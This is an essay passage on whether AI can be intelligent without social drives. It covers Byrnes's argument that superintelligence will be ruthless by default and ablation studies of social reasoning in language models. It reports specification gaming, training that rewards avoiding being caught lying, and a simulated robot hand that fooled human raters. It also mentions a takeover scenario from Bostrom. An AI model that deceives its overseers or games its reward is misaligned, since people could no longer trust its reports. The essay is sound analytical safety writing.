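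### A learning system and a steering system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*), has worked out how a general intelligence might learn from reward and still have no social feelings. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (last revised January 2026), he divides the brain into two systems. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain. Its output is useless at first, and it builds all its knowledge from experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions specified by the genome. It also sends the learning subsystem a reward signal, which is why a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a human's learns to win respect.

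Byrnes illustrates the division with a mouse that runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. Evolution could build this reaction into the brainstem, which has its own crude visual processing, but not into the visual cortex, because the cortex learns from scratch and the genome doesn't determine which neurons will come to represent birds.

The same problem is much harder for kindness, because the steering subsystem has no concept of a friend or an insult. Byrnes suggests that it has crude innate detectors for faces, speech sounds and the like, and that thinking about another person's feelings briefly produces a faint version of them, which the subsystem can detect. This is a hypothesis about circuits that nobody has fully mapped. Byrnes notes that most evolutionary psychologists would place much more innate knowledge in the cortex than he does.

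He sorts possible drives into three groups. The first contains whatever general intelligence needs, probably including curiosity. The second contains the remaining human drives, such as hunger, fear of spiders and the social instincts behind love, guilt and loyalty. The third contains drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He expects developers to build in the first group because their systems won't work without it, and to add drives from the third because they are easy to program and produce what the company wants. They could leave out the human social instincts.

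This depends on whether social instincts belong in the second group. Byrnes mentions capable sociopaths he has known, autistic people and people with schizophrenia, all of whom can have general intelligence despite very different social drives. But none of them grew up with no social drives at all. Byrnes thinks a young AI might need an innate tendency to attend to human speech and activity, because a curious system without one might study the shapes of clouds forever. This tendency would make the AI interested in people without making it care about them.

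### Sympathy and approval as parts of a reward

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes the two social drives he considers most useful for AI. *Sympathy Reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. *Approval Reward* applies when the friend is thinking about oneself, so it makes people want others to like and admire them. In simplified form, the total reward is

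$$R = R_{\text{other}} + aS + bA,$$

where $S$ is how happy the agent believes its friends are, $A$ is how well it believes they think of it, and $R_{\text{other}}$ covers everything else, such as food and curiosity. Byrnes thinks that both social terms are weak in people with psychopathy. If $a$ and $b$ are zero, the agent can still learn exactly what its friends feel, but it has no reason to act on that knowledge unless doing so serves another drive.

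On this account, an agent learns theory of mind and moral knowledge, while its social motivation and moral concern depend on what it is rewarded for. That would explain why the boys with psychopathic tendencies in Jones's study could work out other people's thoughts but reported little concern for victims. The two social drives are harder to separate. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval develops into something closer to conscience, because people also imagine how those they admire would judge them. For example, someone can be ashamed of a lie that nobody will discover.

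### Why Byrnes expects callousness by default

In February 2026, Byrnes argued in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will be callous unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that founds successful companies or invents new sciences must have some way of finding actions that work, because random actions almost never would.
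2. Only two ways work in practice. The AI can imitate skilled people, or it can search for whatever actions will bring about a goal, which Byrnes calls *consequentialism*.
3. Imitation tends to carry over human decency, but it cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know.
4. Superintelligence must go far beyond that, so it will have to rely on search.
5. A search uses any means that works, including lying and harming people, unless its goal rules them out.
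6. Nobody knows how to write a goal that reliably rules them out.

Plenty of evidence from ordinary reinforcement learning supports the fifth step. In a 2020 article on what they call *specification gaming*, DeepMind researchers describe a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

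The same reward can also produce worse behaviour in a more capable agent. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of reward for each lie and loses 20 whenever its trainers catch one. If they catch 10% of lies, the average penalty per lie is 2, so training discourages lying. If the agent becomes capable enough that they catch only 2%, the average penalty falls to 0.4 and training encourages lying. Byrnes describes this as turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

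"Ruthless" is a slightly misleading word here, because a search disregards whatever its goal omits. If the goal truly included other people's welfare, the search would look hard for ways to help them. The sixth step is therefore the difficult one, and it is a claim about the present state of engineering. Byrnes's callous machine would also need an excellent theory of mind to deceive people, so it resembles the laboratory scientist that knows what the chemist believes and doesn't care.

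### Putting social drives into a machine

In his later *Notes*, Byrnes asks what would happen if developers added the two drives. Sympathy alone could go badly wrong, because the surest way to maximise people's pleasure might be to strap them to tables and give them heroin. He hopes approval would counteract this, since people who take pride in respecting others' wishes don't drug them for their own good. He would leave out spite, which he thinks comes from the same circuits when the other person is an enemy. The simplest way to do that would be to make the machine treat everybody as a friend.

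He outlines three steps for building the drives:

- The designers need to locate the machine's concepts of human emotions, perhaps by letting it watch people and then examining its network.
- The machine has to use those concepts when it deals with people, so paying attention to people should itself be rewarding.
- Its thoughts about people's feelings have to trigger the reward. Videos could be enough to train sympathy, but approval requires live conversation, because nobody in a video is thinking about the machine.

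Even if these steps worked, the machine might care about the wrong things. People sympathize with some animals and not others, and a machine could ignore humans or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The strength of each drive matters too. Byrnes reasons that a very weak sympathy drive would have no effect and a very strong one would override everything else, so some setting in between should work, but he doesn't know what it is. Yoshida and Man's coupling weight $w$ is a very simple version of the sympathy term, and Sanyal found that the strength such an agent needed varied greatly with its circumstances.

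An agent can also win approval by deception. In a 2017 experiment by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it when it seemed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Byrnes thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because it affects people's reactions more directly.

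He also worries that approval keeps people decent partly because they might get caught. If so, approval could fail to restrain a machine too powerful to face that risk. He concludes that pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if it develops in the right way. His preferred route starts with an innate dislike of confusion. Someone who loves understanding things tends to admire others who do, and may come to take pride in being honest and clear. He admits that the plan is convoluted and expects it to fail, but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

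### Language models use both sources

Language models complicate Byrnes's division between imitation and search, because developers train them with both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In a February essay, Byrnes argued that nearly all of their ability comes from pretraining, which would explain why they are not ruthless. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, and suggested that models could become good at pursuing goals while keeping the human-like aims they started with.

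It seems quite possible for an artificial agent to plan and search for ways to get what it wants without being ruthless, since most people do. Training a model to imitate people might give it human motives, or at least habits that have the same effect. But a model could also learn to write like a considerate person without being considerate, so its tone is weak evidence of concern. A better test is to change the model's reasoning or values and see whether it still cooperates.

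Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position went from the Stone Age to modern science without outside help. To match them, he argues, the models would have to keep updating their weights with their own discoveries, and something would have to select which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. He thinks the selection would have to depend on whether ideas achieve some goal, and that this would gradually dilute what the models had learned from people.

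Another commenter answered that developers could keep training the models' character as they learn. A simple calculation shows what difference that could make. Suppose that a model starts with an amount $H$ of human-derived training and later adds an amount $N$ of its own, of which a fraction $c$ trains its character. The human-derived and character training together make up a share

$$\frac{H+cN}{H+N}$$

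of the total. With $H = 10$, $N = 990$ and no character training, the share is 1%. If a tenth of the new training is for character, the share is 10.9%, and it never falls below 10% however long the process continues. The amount of training is only a rough guide to its influence, and a large share of badly designed character training might do little good. But the dilution that Byrnes predicts is not inevitable.

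### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Byrnes claimed that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never figure things out "way beyond the human-created training data". This was a common view. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) classed AI's mathematical achievements up to that point as either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. The results since then are a hard test of this view.

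On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof shows that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, a smooth force can drive a fluid initially at rest to unbounded speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents running on one internal model found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and a computer-checked version took another 17 hours. The agents sent 2.7 million messages during the effort. Employees set the problem, moved agents to it after a success on a related problem, and passed useful ideas between groups.

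Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the result controversial. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute makes this proof a less reliable test of how far a model can go beyond human ideas.

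In October, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 of the about 4,000 long-standing maths problems it had tried, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt and took an average of about three hours of computing. One result was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said this step used many ideas people had already toyed with.

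Then, on November 20, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that their proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. At first glance, Keating thought the proof used something completely different from the October result. In March, Terence Tao had said that a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's announcement, which says that he guided the work to the right setting but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

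These results make it very hard to argue that language models can only recombine what people already know. A single proof, however hard, is not the same as thousands of years of new science in a sealed box, as a defender of Byrnes could point out, and people steered this work, so the models were not sealed off. But if his claim is only about the sealed box, it no longer limits what language models can do over days or weeks, as most readers in February would have thought it did.

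The results weaken Byrnes's argument about callousness less. He allowed that someone might get language models far beyond human knowledge by making them rely more on search. Mathematics suits that approach well, because a computer can check a proof and reward success without human judgement. OpenAI did not say how much of its model's skill came from imitation and how much from reward. If most of it came from reward, Byrnes would expect the model to be more ruthless than earlier ones, but we can't tell from a proof about fluids whether it is.

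Bostrom's *Superintelligence* imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing equipment to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without doing anything like this, which shows that a system can help solve a famously hard problem without being willing to sacrifice everything for it. However, Claude also had no opportunity to take over the solar system. Understanding AI adds that this kind of skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, to tasks such as planning a wedding. Someone who doubts that general intelligence can do without social abilities would want to see an AI succeed at such tasks.

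### Intelligence that agents learn from one another

Byrnes treats other people mainly as something an intelligent agent might learn about. Other researchers think an agent becomes intelligent by living among others. Bruce Edmonds and Carlos Gershenson (2012) defended a version of this view in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*. They argued that nobody could design a program in advance that would pass for a human in conversation, as the Turing test requires, and that a machine would need to learn within a human culture for a long time to do so.

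Their argument includes a mathematical example of something that a system can learn but nobody can systematically design. Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run forever. Every finite list of programs has a correct table of which ones stop, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can produce that table for every list. A learner can still arrive at the right table by marking every program as "runs forever", starting them all, and changing an entry whenever a program stops. The table eventually becomes correct, although the learner can never be sure that this has happened.

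The example shows that learning can achieve things that advance design can't, but the learner in it never meets anybody. The case for social learning depends on the test, since passing for a human requires knowing how humans talk. Results from language models have since confirmed this. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and GPT-4.5 at the same time, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. The model had learned from an immense amount of human culture, but from text rather than by growing up in a community.

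*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), by Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, makes a broader case that doesn't depend on imitating people. It argues that an agent stops improving once it has mastered its environment, but that other learning agents can keep it improving, because each improvement by one sets a new problem for the rest. OpenAI found an example the same year in simulated games of hide-and-seek, where agents learned to use tools without being rewarded for it. Hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move.

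*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to cooperation and culture. It proposes that AI will mainly run short of new data, which societies of agents can generate by competing and building on one another's discoveries. AlphaZero is a minimal case, since it played only against itself. The mathematical results offer some support, because thousands of communicating agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. But those agents were copies of one model, and three hours of computing per problem in October leaves little room for a large society.

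Two DeepMind experiments show what agents can learn from others. Max Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a game in which teams try to steal each other's flag. The agents learned to guard their base and follow teammates, and they beat strong human players. People who played alongside them rated them as more collaborative than human teammates. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, sometimes with an expert to follow. The agent learned to copy the expert's route and repeat it after the expert had left, including when the expert was a human it had never encountered.

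Agents that learn from reward have a reason to learn what others will do, which could develop into theory of mind, but no comparable reason to care about others. The agents trained to play Capture the Flag received rewards for winning, and a teammate that follows you to help capture the flag can be very pleasant to play with even if it doesn't care about you.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo and colleagues tested how agents treat each other in two simple games. In one, two agents gathered apples, and either could use a beam to remove the other from the game for a while. They did this more when apples were scarce or when their neural networks were larger. In the other game, two wolves earned more reward when both were near their prey at the moment of capture, and larger networks made them more cooperative. Greater ability helped the agents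 learn the complicated strategy that earned more reward, which was aiming the beam in the first game and hunting together in the second.

Edward Hughes and colleagues, also mostly at DeepMind, changed the reward in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Their agents ate apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a nearby river, and cleaning earned no reward. Agents rewarded only for their own apples mostly neglected the river, even though they always learned alongside one another. When the researchers added a penalty for having more than the others, the agents cleaned the river.

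## What happens when social reasoning is removed from a language model

Language models learn a great deal about social life from their training text, unlike agents that learn only from reward in simple games. Researchers can therefore study the question by disabling the parts of a trained model that seem to handle social reasoning. If the model also gets worse at mathematics, the two abilities probably rely on some of the same parts of the model.

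A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of artificial neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network and produces a single number, called its *activation*. A large model has millions of unlabeled neurons, so researchers first have to find the ones that matter for a given task.

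### How researchers find the neurons for a task

One method borrows the *localizer* from brain scanning. A localizer compares activity during two closely matched tasks, only one of which needs the ability being studied. For theory of mind, researchers usually use the same kinds of false-belief and outdated-photograph stories as Saxe and Kanwisher. They run both sets of stories through a model, select the units whose activations differ most between the sets, set those units to zero and test the model again. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and Tuckute (2025) found that disabling the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on a theory-of-mind test in some models but not in others.

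A localizer can easily pick the wrong units. A unit might respond to belief stories only because they mention people more often, and a unit can be active during a task without affecting the answer. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested for this problem in 11 language models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They disabled the 1% of units that responded most to the contrast and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen or least responsive units. Disabling the theory-of-mind units did not lower theory-of-mind scores significantly more than disabling the comparison units.

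Jamaa and colleagues also picked units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic. Disabling these lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind tests more than disabling the units picked using the belief stories. That could mean that tracking beliefs relies on general reasoning. But scores on a mathematics test fell most when they disabled the units that responded *least* to the difference between hard and easy arithmetic, which suggests that the localizer wasn't finding the right units at all. The theory-of-mind localizer used only ten stories of each kind.

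*Attribution patching* looks for neurons that affect the answer. It starts with two versions of a problem that are almost identical but have different answers. For example, Ali has just won a competition and feels joyful, or he has just lost it and feels sad. Each neuron then gets a score:

$$\text{score} = (z - z')\,g.$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's activation on the original version, $z'$ is its activation on the altered version, and $g$ is the gradient, meaning how much the model's preference for the right answer rises per unit of activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 when Ali wins and 1 when he loses, and $g$ is 0.2. Its score is 0.4, which estimates how much the preference would shift if the neuron's activation were changed from 3 to 1. If another neuron's activation falls from 5 to 0 but its $g$ is zero, its score is zero because the answer doesn't depend on it.

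This is much faster than swapping activations one neuron at a time, because a computer can calculate all the gradients for a problem together. But the formula assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change in activation, which is only roughly true, so researchers still have to interfere with the top-scoring neurons to find out whether they matter.

### Evidence that social reasoning is separable

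In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (August 2026) applied attribution patching to six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks in four domains: 8 on language (such as grammatical agreement), 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and 9 on social reasoning. They chose these domains because each relies on a different network in the human brain. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

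The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set has 2,000 neurons, two tasks share about 460 neurons at the first figure and about 120 at the second. Two random sets of that size from a model with 2 million neurons would share about two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce. Social tasks overlapped with one another by 8.6%, the lowest figure for any domain.

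Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons for one task and tested the model on a different task. The table gives the average loss of accuracy across the six models, in percentage points.

| Neurons ablated | Loss on tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

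The pattern is the same in all four rows, but it is weakest for social reasoning. The difference between 7.9 and 2.0 is not statistically significant ($p = 0.074$). Social tasks also lost more points from the ablation of social neurons (7.9) than from the ablation of other domains' neurons (3.7), but that difference is not significant either ($p = 0.146$). With only nine social tasks, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, so I don't read this as evidence against a social module.

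A bigger problem is that Han and colleagues' main "ablation" experiment gave the chosen neurons misleading activations instead of switching them off. While the model read that Ali had won, the researchers gave these neurons the activations they would have had if he had lost. This pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which is worse than removing the neurons' contribution. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried setting the neurons to zero, which lowered scores by only 1.5 points on social tasks and 0.6 on the rest. Setting them to their average activation lowered scores by 1.9 and 0.6 points.

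Han and colleagues prefer their substitution to zeroing because zero can be an abnormal value that disrupts a network in ways unrelated to social reasoning. That is a good reason to distrust a large loss after zeroing, but it doesn't explain a small one. A model that loses 1.5 points still has nearly all of its social reasoning, so the experiment can't show how well the model would perform without it.

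Disabling more neurons does more damage to the targeted domain, but also to the others. In the same model, Han and colleagues varied the share of ablated neurons, again using the misleading activations. At 0.05%, the average loss was 15.0 points within the targeted domain and 1.2 outside it. At 5%, it was 43.0 within and 16.6 outside. Using this method to remove most of a domain would therefore harm the others considerably.

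The separation might also reflect vocabulary, since the social tasks are full of people and feelings. Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the tasks into four groups, first by shared neurons and then by how similar the prompts were in wording or meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the grouping by neurons matched the four domains at 0.78, while the best grouping by prompt reached 0.39. In GPT-2, a small early model that fails nearly all the reasoning tasks, only the language tasks separated clearly from the rest. Topic probably explains some of the overlap in neurons, but not all of it.

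Han and colleagues explain the separation by *interference*. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to narrow down the suspects, work out their motives and follow the path of a bullet at the same time. If the same neurons did all three jobs, the signals would get mixed up, and learning about bullets could overwrite what the model had learned about motives. A brain might also separate its functions to save energy, but this wouldn't explain the separation in models, because training doesn't penalise them for using more neurons. Han and colleagues conclude that separation may be a general feature of intelligent systems, which would help a designer who wanted to leave social reasoning out. However, brains and language models are not independent evidence for that conclusion, because the models learn from human writing, which already tends to cover mathematics and relationships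 in different books.

#### Building the separation in

Designers can also train a model to keep its abilities apart. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, work that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, started with pretrained models of 135 million to 3 billion weights. They copied every layer four times and assigned the copies, or *experts*, to language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A small network called a *router* chooses which expert processes each token. Training had three stages:

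1. The researchers trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples. The logic examples included mathematics problems, and the social ones covered irony, deceit, emotions and false beliefs. Another language model had labelled each part of each answer with the expert that should handle it.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the router on the same examples, so that it learned to choose without the labels.
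3. They trained the whole system on 939,000 general examples. Nothing forced the experts to keep their roles at this stage, but they largely did.

The researchers could then remove one expert and leave the other three running. In the versions with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that the social expert had been interfering.

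| Model | GSM8K, all experts present | MATH, all experts present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 34.7% | 4.6% |
| 3 billion weights | 57.2% | 13.0% |

The standard error on GSM8K is 1.3–1.4 points, so the slight gain there could be chance. Even so, removing the social expert did no obvious harm to mathematics, which is the clearest result in favour of separability. But the model may have kept most of its social reasoning without the expert that was supposed to provide it. Every expert began as a copy of a layer from a pretrained model, so the three that remained still had whatever that model had learned about people. The ablations used the two mathematics tests and two broad collections of questions, but no dedicated test of theory of mind.

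The models are also very small by current standards. One with 3 billion weights scores 13% on MATH, so it has little mathematical ability to lose. AlKhamissi and colleagues have not shown that the method works on larger models. The 3-billion-weight model failed to specialise when they tried the more common design, in which the experts share part of each layer.

### Evidence that social reasoning is entangled with other abilities

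In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed individual weights instead of neurons. They estimated how much a small change to each weight would increase a model's errors on theory-of-mind questions. They selected the most sensitive weights, excluded any that were also important for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining ones with an average value. This changed roughly 0.001% of the model's weights, depending on the model.

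In Llama-3.2-3B, the average theory-of-mind score fell from 50.6% to 42.9%, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score fell from 66.9% to 43.4%, and text prediction worsened more than in Llama. Changing randomly chosen weights had no such effect. However, most of the models also did worse on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, and many had trouble repeating a passage they had just read.

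The trouble with repetition points to the cause. Most of these models keep track of word order with *rotary position embedding*, which rotates the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on its position. The sensitive weights are closely involved in using this information, so changing them made the models attend to the wrong parts of a text. The same procedure did not harm Jamba, a model that doesn't use rotary position embedding. Its theory-of-mind score rose from 61.8% to 63.4%.

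A model that loses track of a story will make mistakes about plain facts, such as what was in a basket, as well as about what a character believes. The scores on separate questions fit this explanation. Altering one version of Llama-3-8B raised its accuracy from 87.5% to 96.0% on stories in which a character had read a misleading label without looking inside the container, and lowered it from 41% to 17% on stories in which the character had opened the container. The altered model could still attribute a false belief to someone, but it apparently could no longer tell from the story whether the person had looked.

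Wu and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that theory of mind depends on a very general ability, but not that general abilities depend on theory of mind. The reported effect is also somewhat inflated, because they tried many different numbers of weights and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most.

#### Implied meaning and keeping track of things

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) studied the link between theory of mind and *pragmatics*, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond their literal words. For example, someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the window shut. Across 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, a model's average score on 22 theory-of-mind datasets correlated with its average score on 16 pragmatics datasets at $r = 0.68$.

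Better models tend to do better at everything, so theory-of-mind and pragmatics scores would correlate to some extent even if the two abilities shared no specialized mechanism. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore predicted each model's pragmatics score from its size, its type and either its theory-of-mind score or its performance on two general language tests. Adding the theory-of-mind score improved the prediction more. This helps, but a test of general reasoning, such as mathematics, would have been a fairer comparison than the language tests.

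They then ran ablations in 20 of the models, using far better localizers than Jamaa and colleagues had. With a language model's help, they wrote 1,400 new items, 100 for each type of story, covering false beliefs, irony, economic games and moral responsibility. Disabling up to 1% of units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than disabling the same number of unresponsive units did. Scores on the two language tests did not clearly fall, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that they fell less than pragmatics scores. Three of the eight localizers accounted for most of the effect.

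A link between theory of mind and pragmatics is only a small problem for separating social from general reasoning, because understanding a hint is itself a social skill. The bigger problem is that the same ablations did similar damage to *entity tracking*, the ability to keep track of where things are as they move. An artificial chemist needs this ability to know which flask now holds the acid, and might lose it if a designer removed these units to eliminate theory of mind.

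#### How modular is a very large model?

Many recent large models have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which a router sends each token to a few of many experts. Nobody assigns the experts roles. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested whether such experts form natural modules in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* The model, Command A+, has 218 billion weights and 128 routed experts, 8 of which process each token. They recorded which experts handled which material, then preregistered six groups of 16 experts, one each for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.

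The researchers counted a group as a module if disabling it reduced performance on its own subject more than disabling 16 random experts did, and reduced performance on any other subject by no more than a third as much. Under their stricter statistical rule, only the Arabic group passed. Disabling it raised the model's prediction error by 1.80 units on Arabic text and by 0.43 on English, the next most affected language. The increase on Arabic is equivalent to choosing among about 49 equally likely tokens instead of 8.

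The other groups mostly had real effects but were not clearly separate, and the results often depended on how the researchers measured them. Spanish looked like a module on one set of texts but was borderline on another. Mathematics looked fairly separate when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to a correct solution. But when the model had to solve problems, disabling the mathematics experts cut accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on a general exam. These two figures are imprecise because they come from only 25 and 80 questions.

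Salomone and colleagues did not test social reasoning. They suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, while mathematics and general reasoning use many of the same steps. If so, social reasoning might or might not separate well, because stories about people have a distinctive vocabulary, but working out what someone believes also takes general reasoning.

### Why the results differ

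These experiments interfered with very different things:

| Study | Weights, in billions | What the researchers disabled or changed | Social abilities they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 24–123 | 0.1% of neurons, by effect on the answer | Emotions, beliefs, goals, roles, norms |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 0.135–3 | One of four specially trained experts | No dedicated test |
| Jamaa and colleagues | 3–72 | 1% of units, by activity | False beliefs |
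| Wu and colleagues | Mostly 1–8 | About 0.001% of weights | What characters know or believe |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | 0.5–72 | Up to 1% of units, by activity | Theory of mind, implied meaning |
| Salomone and colleagues | 218 | 16 of 128 experts | None |

The definition of "social" probably explains a lot. None of Han and colleagues' nine social tasks is a false-belief test. In their belief task, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle inside, and the model must choose whether he believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. The model can answer without separating Ali's beliefs from the facts. The test with Sally's marble does require that separation, so it depends much more on tracking who saw what. If Han and colleagues added such a test, I would expect the neurons it relies on to overlap more with those for formal reasoning.

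The results also depend on how much of the model is disabled. Han and colleagues found the clearest separation when they disabled only the few neurons with the highest scores, and it faded as they included more. Salomone and colleagues disabled an eighth of the routed experts, a much less selective change, so it isn't surprising that they found less separation. They also used a stricter standard, judging each group of experts by the subject it harmed most, while Han and colleagues averaged the damage over all the other tasks. By that average, Han and colleagues' social neurons did about a quarter as much damage to other domains as to their own (2.0 against 7.9 points), which seems to meet the one-third limit, but the average doesn't show how much they harmed the worst-affected task.

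Model size is a weaker explanation. Han and colleagues found that separation did not increase steadily with size between 24 and 123 billion weights, and Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear difference in the effects of ablation between small, medium and large models. A model may need to be competent at social tasks before it can have neurons for them, but beyond that point, size doesn't seem to determine the degree of separation.

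Theory of mind needs general abilities such as following a text and tracking objects, so damage to those abilities harms it. There is much less evidence that mathematics or physics needs theory of mind. My best guess is therefore that the dependence is mostly one-way, which would favour the possibility of a mind that is good at chemistry but can't tell what its colleagues believe. This is only a guess, because none of these studies removed most of a model's social reasoning and left its other abilities intact. All the models are also much weaker than those that produced the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and Han and colleagues tested short answers rather than long chains of reasoning.

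### What a finished model can't tell us about training

Suppose someone managed to remove social reasoning cleanly from a model, and the model remained excellent at chemistry. It would still have learned chemistry while it had social knowledge, just as EVR developed his intelligence before his brain was damaged.

Disabling social reasoning in a trained model doesn't show whether the model needed it to learn other skills, such as entity tracking. A model might first learn to track objects from stories in which people hide things from one another, because such stories make little sense otherwise. It could later use the same neurons to follow chemicals from flask to flask. Disabling the neurons that represent people's beliefs would leave the tracking neurons in place, so the model could still do chemistry. Without the stories, it might have learned to track objects much later or less well, or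 it might have learned just as quickly from laboratory notebooks, and the ablation would give the same result either way.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If disabling a model's social neurons ruined its mathematics, that would show only that this model had learned to use those neurons for both social reasoning and mathematics. A model trained on little social text might have developed separate neurons for mathematics.

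Redundancy makes even the finished model hard to interpret. If either of two groups of neurons can do a job, disabling one has no effect, and the ability appears not to depend on that group. This seems to happen in practice. Salomone and colleagues disabled up to 32 of the experts used most across all kinds of material, and accuracy on a general exam fell by only about 11 points. A small drop in performance after disabling neurons can therefore mean either that they were irrelevant or that others took over.

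To find out whether a model needs social knowledge to become intelligent, researchers have to change its training data, for example by filtering the text.

### Why none of this measures moral concern

Two of Han and colleagues' social tasks are about norms. In one, Ali lets a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake, and the model must label this moral or immoral. This tests moral knowledge, much like the lists of acts that Aharoni and colleagues gave to prisoners. A system that didn't care about anyone could get every item right. Because Han and colleagues put these tasks in the same domain as tasks about beliefs and emotions, their main results also don't show whether moral knowledge and theory of mind use different neurons.

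The other studies also don't test how a model would treat people. Business ethics was among the exam subjects where scores fell most in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but an exam score doesn't show how a model would act. Tsvilodub and colleagues used stories about moral responsibility to locate units for theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues' model gave colder, more analytical replies without its social expert, but its tone could change without any change in how it would treat people. No model in these experiments could gain anything by harming a person or had to give anything up to help one. The experiments don't measure social motivation either, since no model could choose between seeking company or approval and doing something else.

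To test for concern, researchers would have to put the ablated model in the laboratory, let it move the toxic reagent, and see whether it warned the chemist when a warning would delay the afternoon's run. Even if it stayed silent, they couldn't conclude that it lacked concern, because a model that had lost its theory of mind might not know that she needed a warning.

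## How language models treat others when their reasoning or values are changed

Some researchers change how long a model reasons or what it has learned to value, then observe how it treats others. These studies bear more directly on whether an intelligent system will also be decent than studies that disable a model's social reasoning, but most of the evidence comes from hypothetical questions and games played for worthless points.

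### Why free-riding pays

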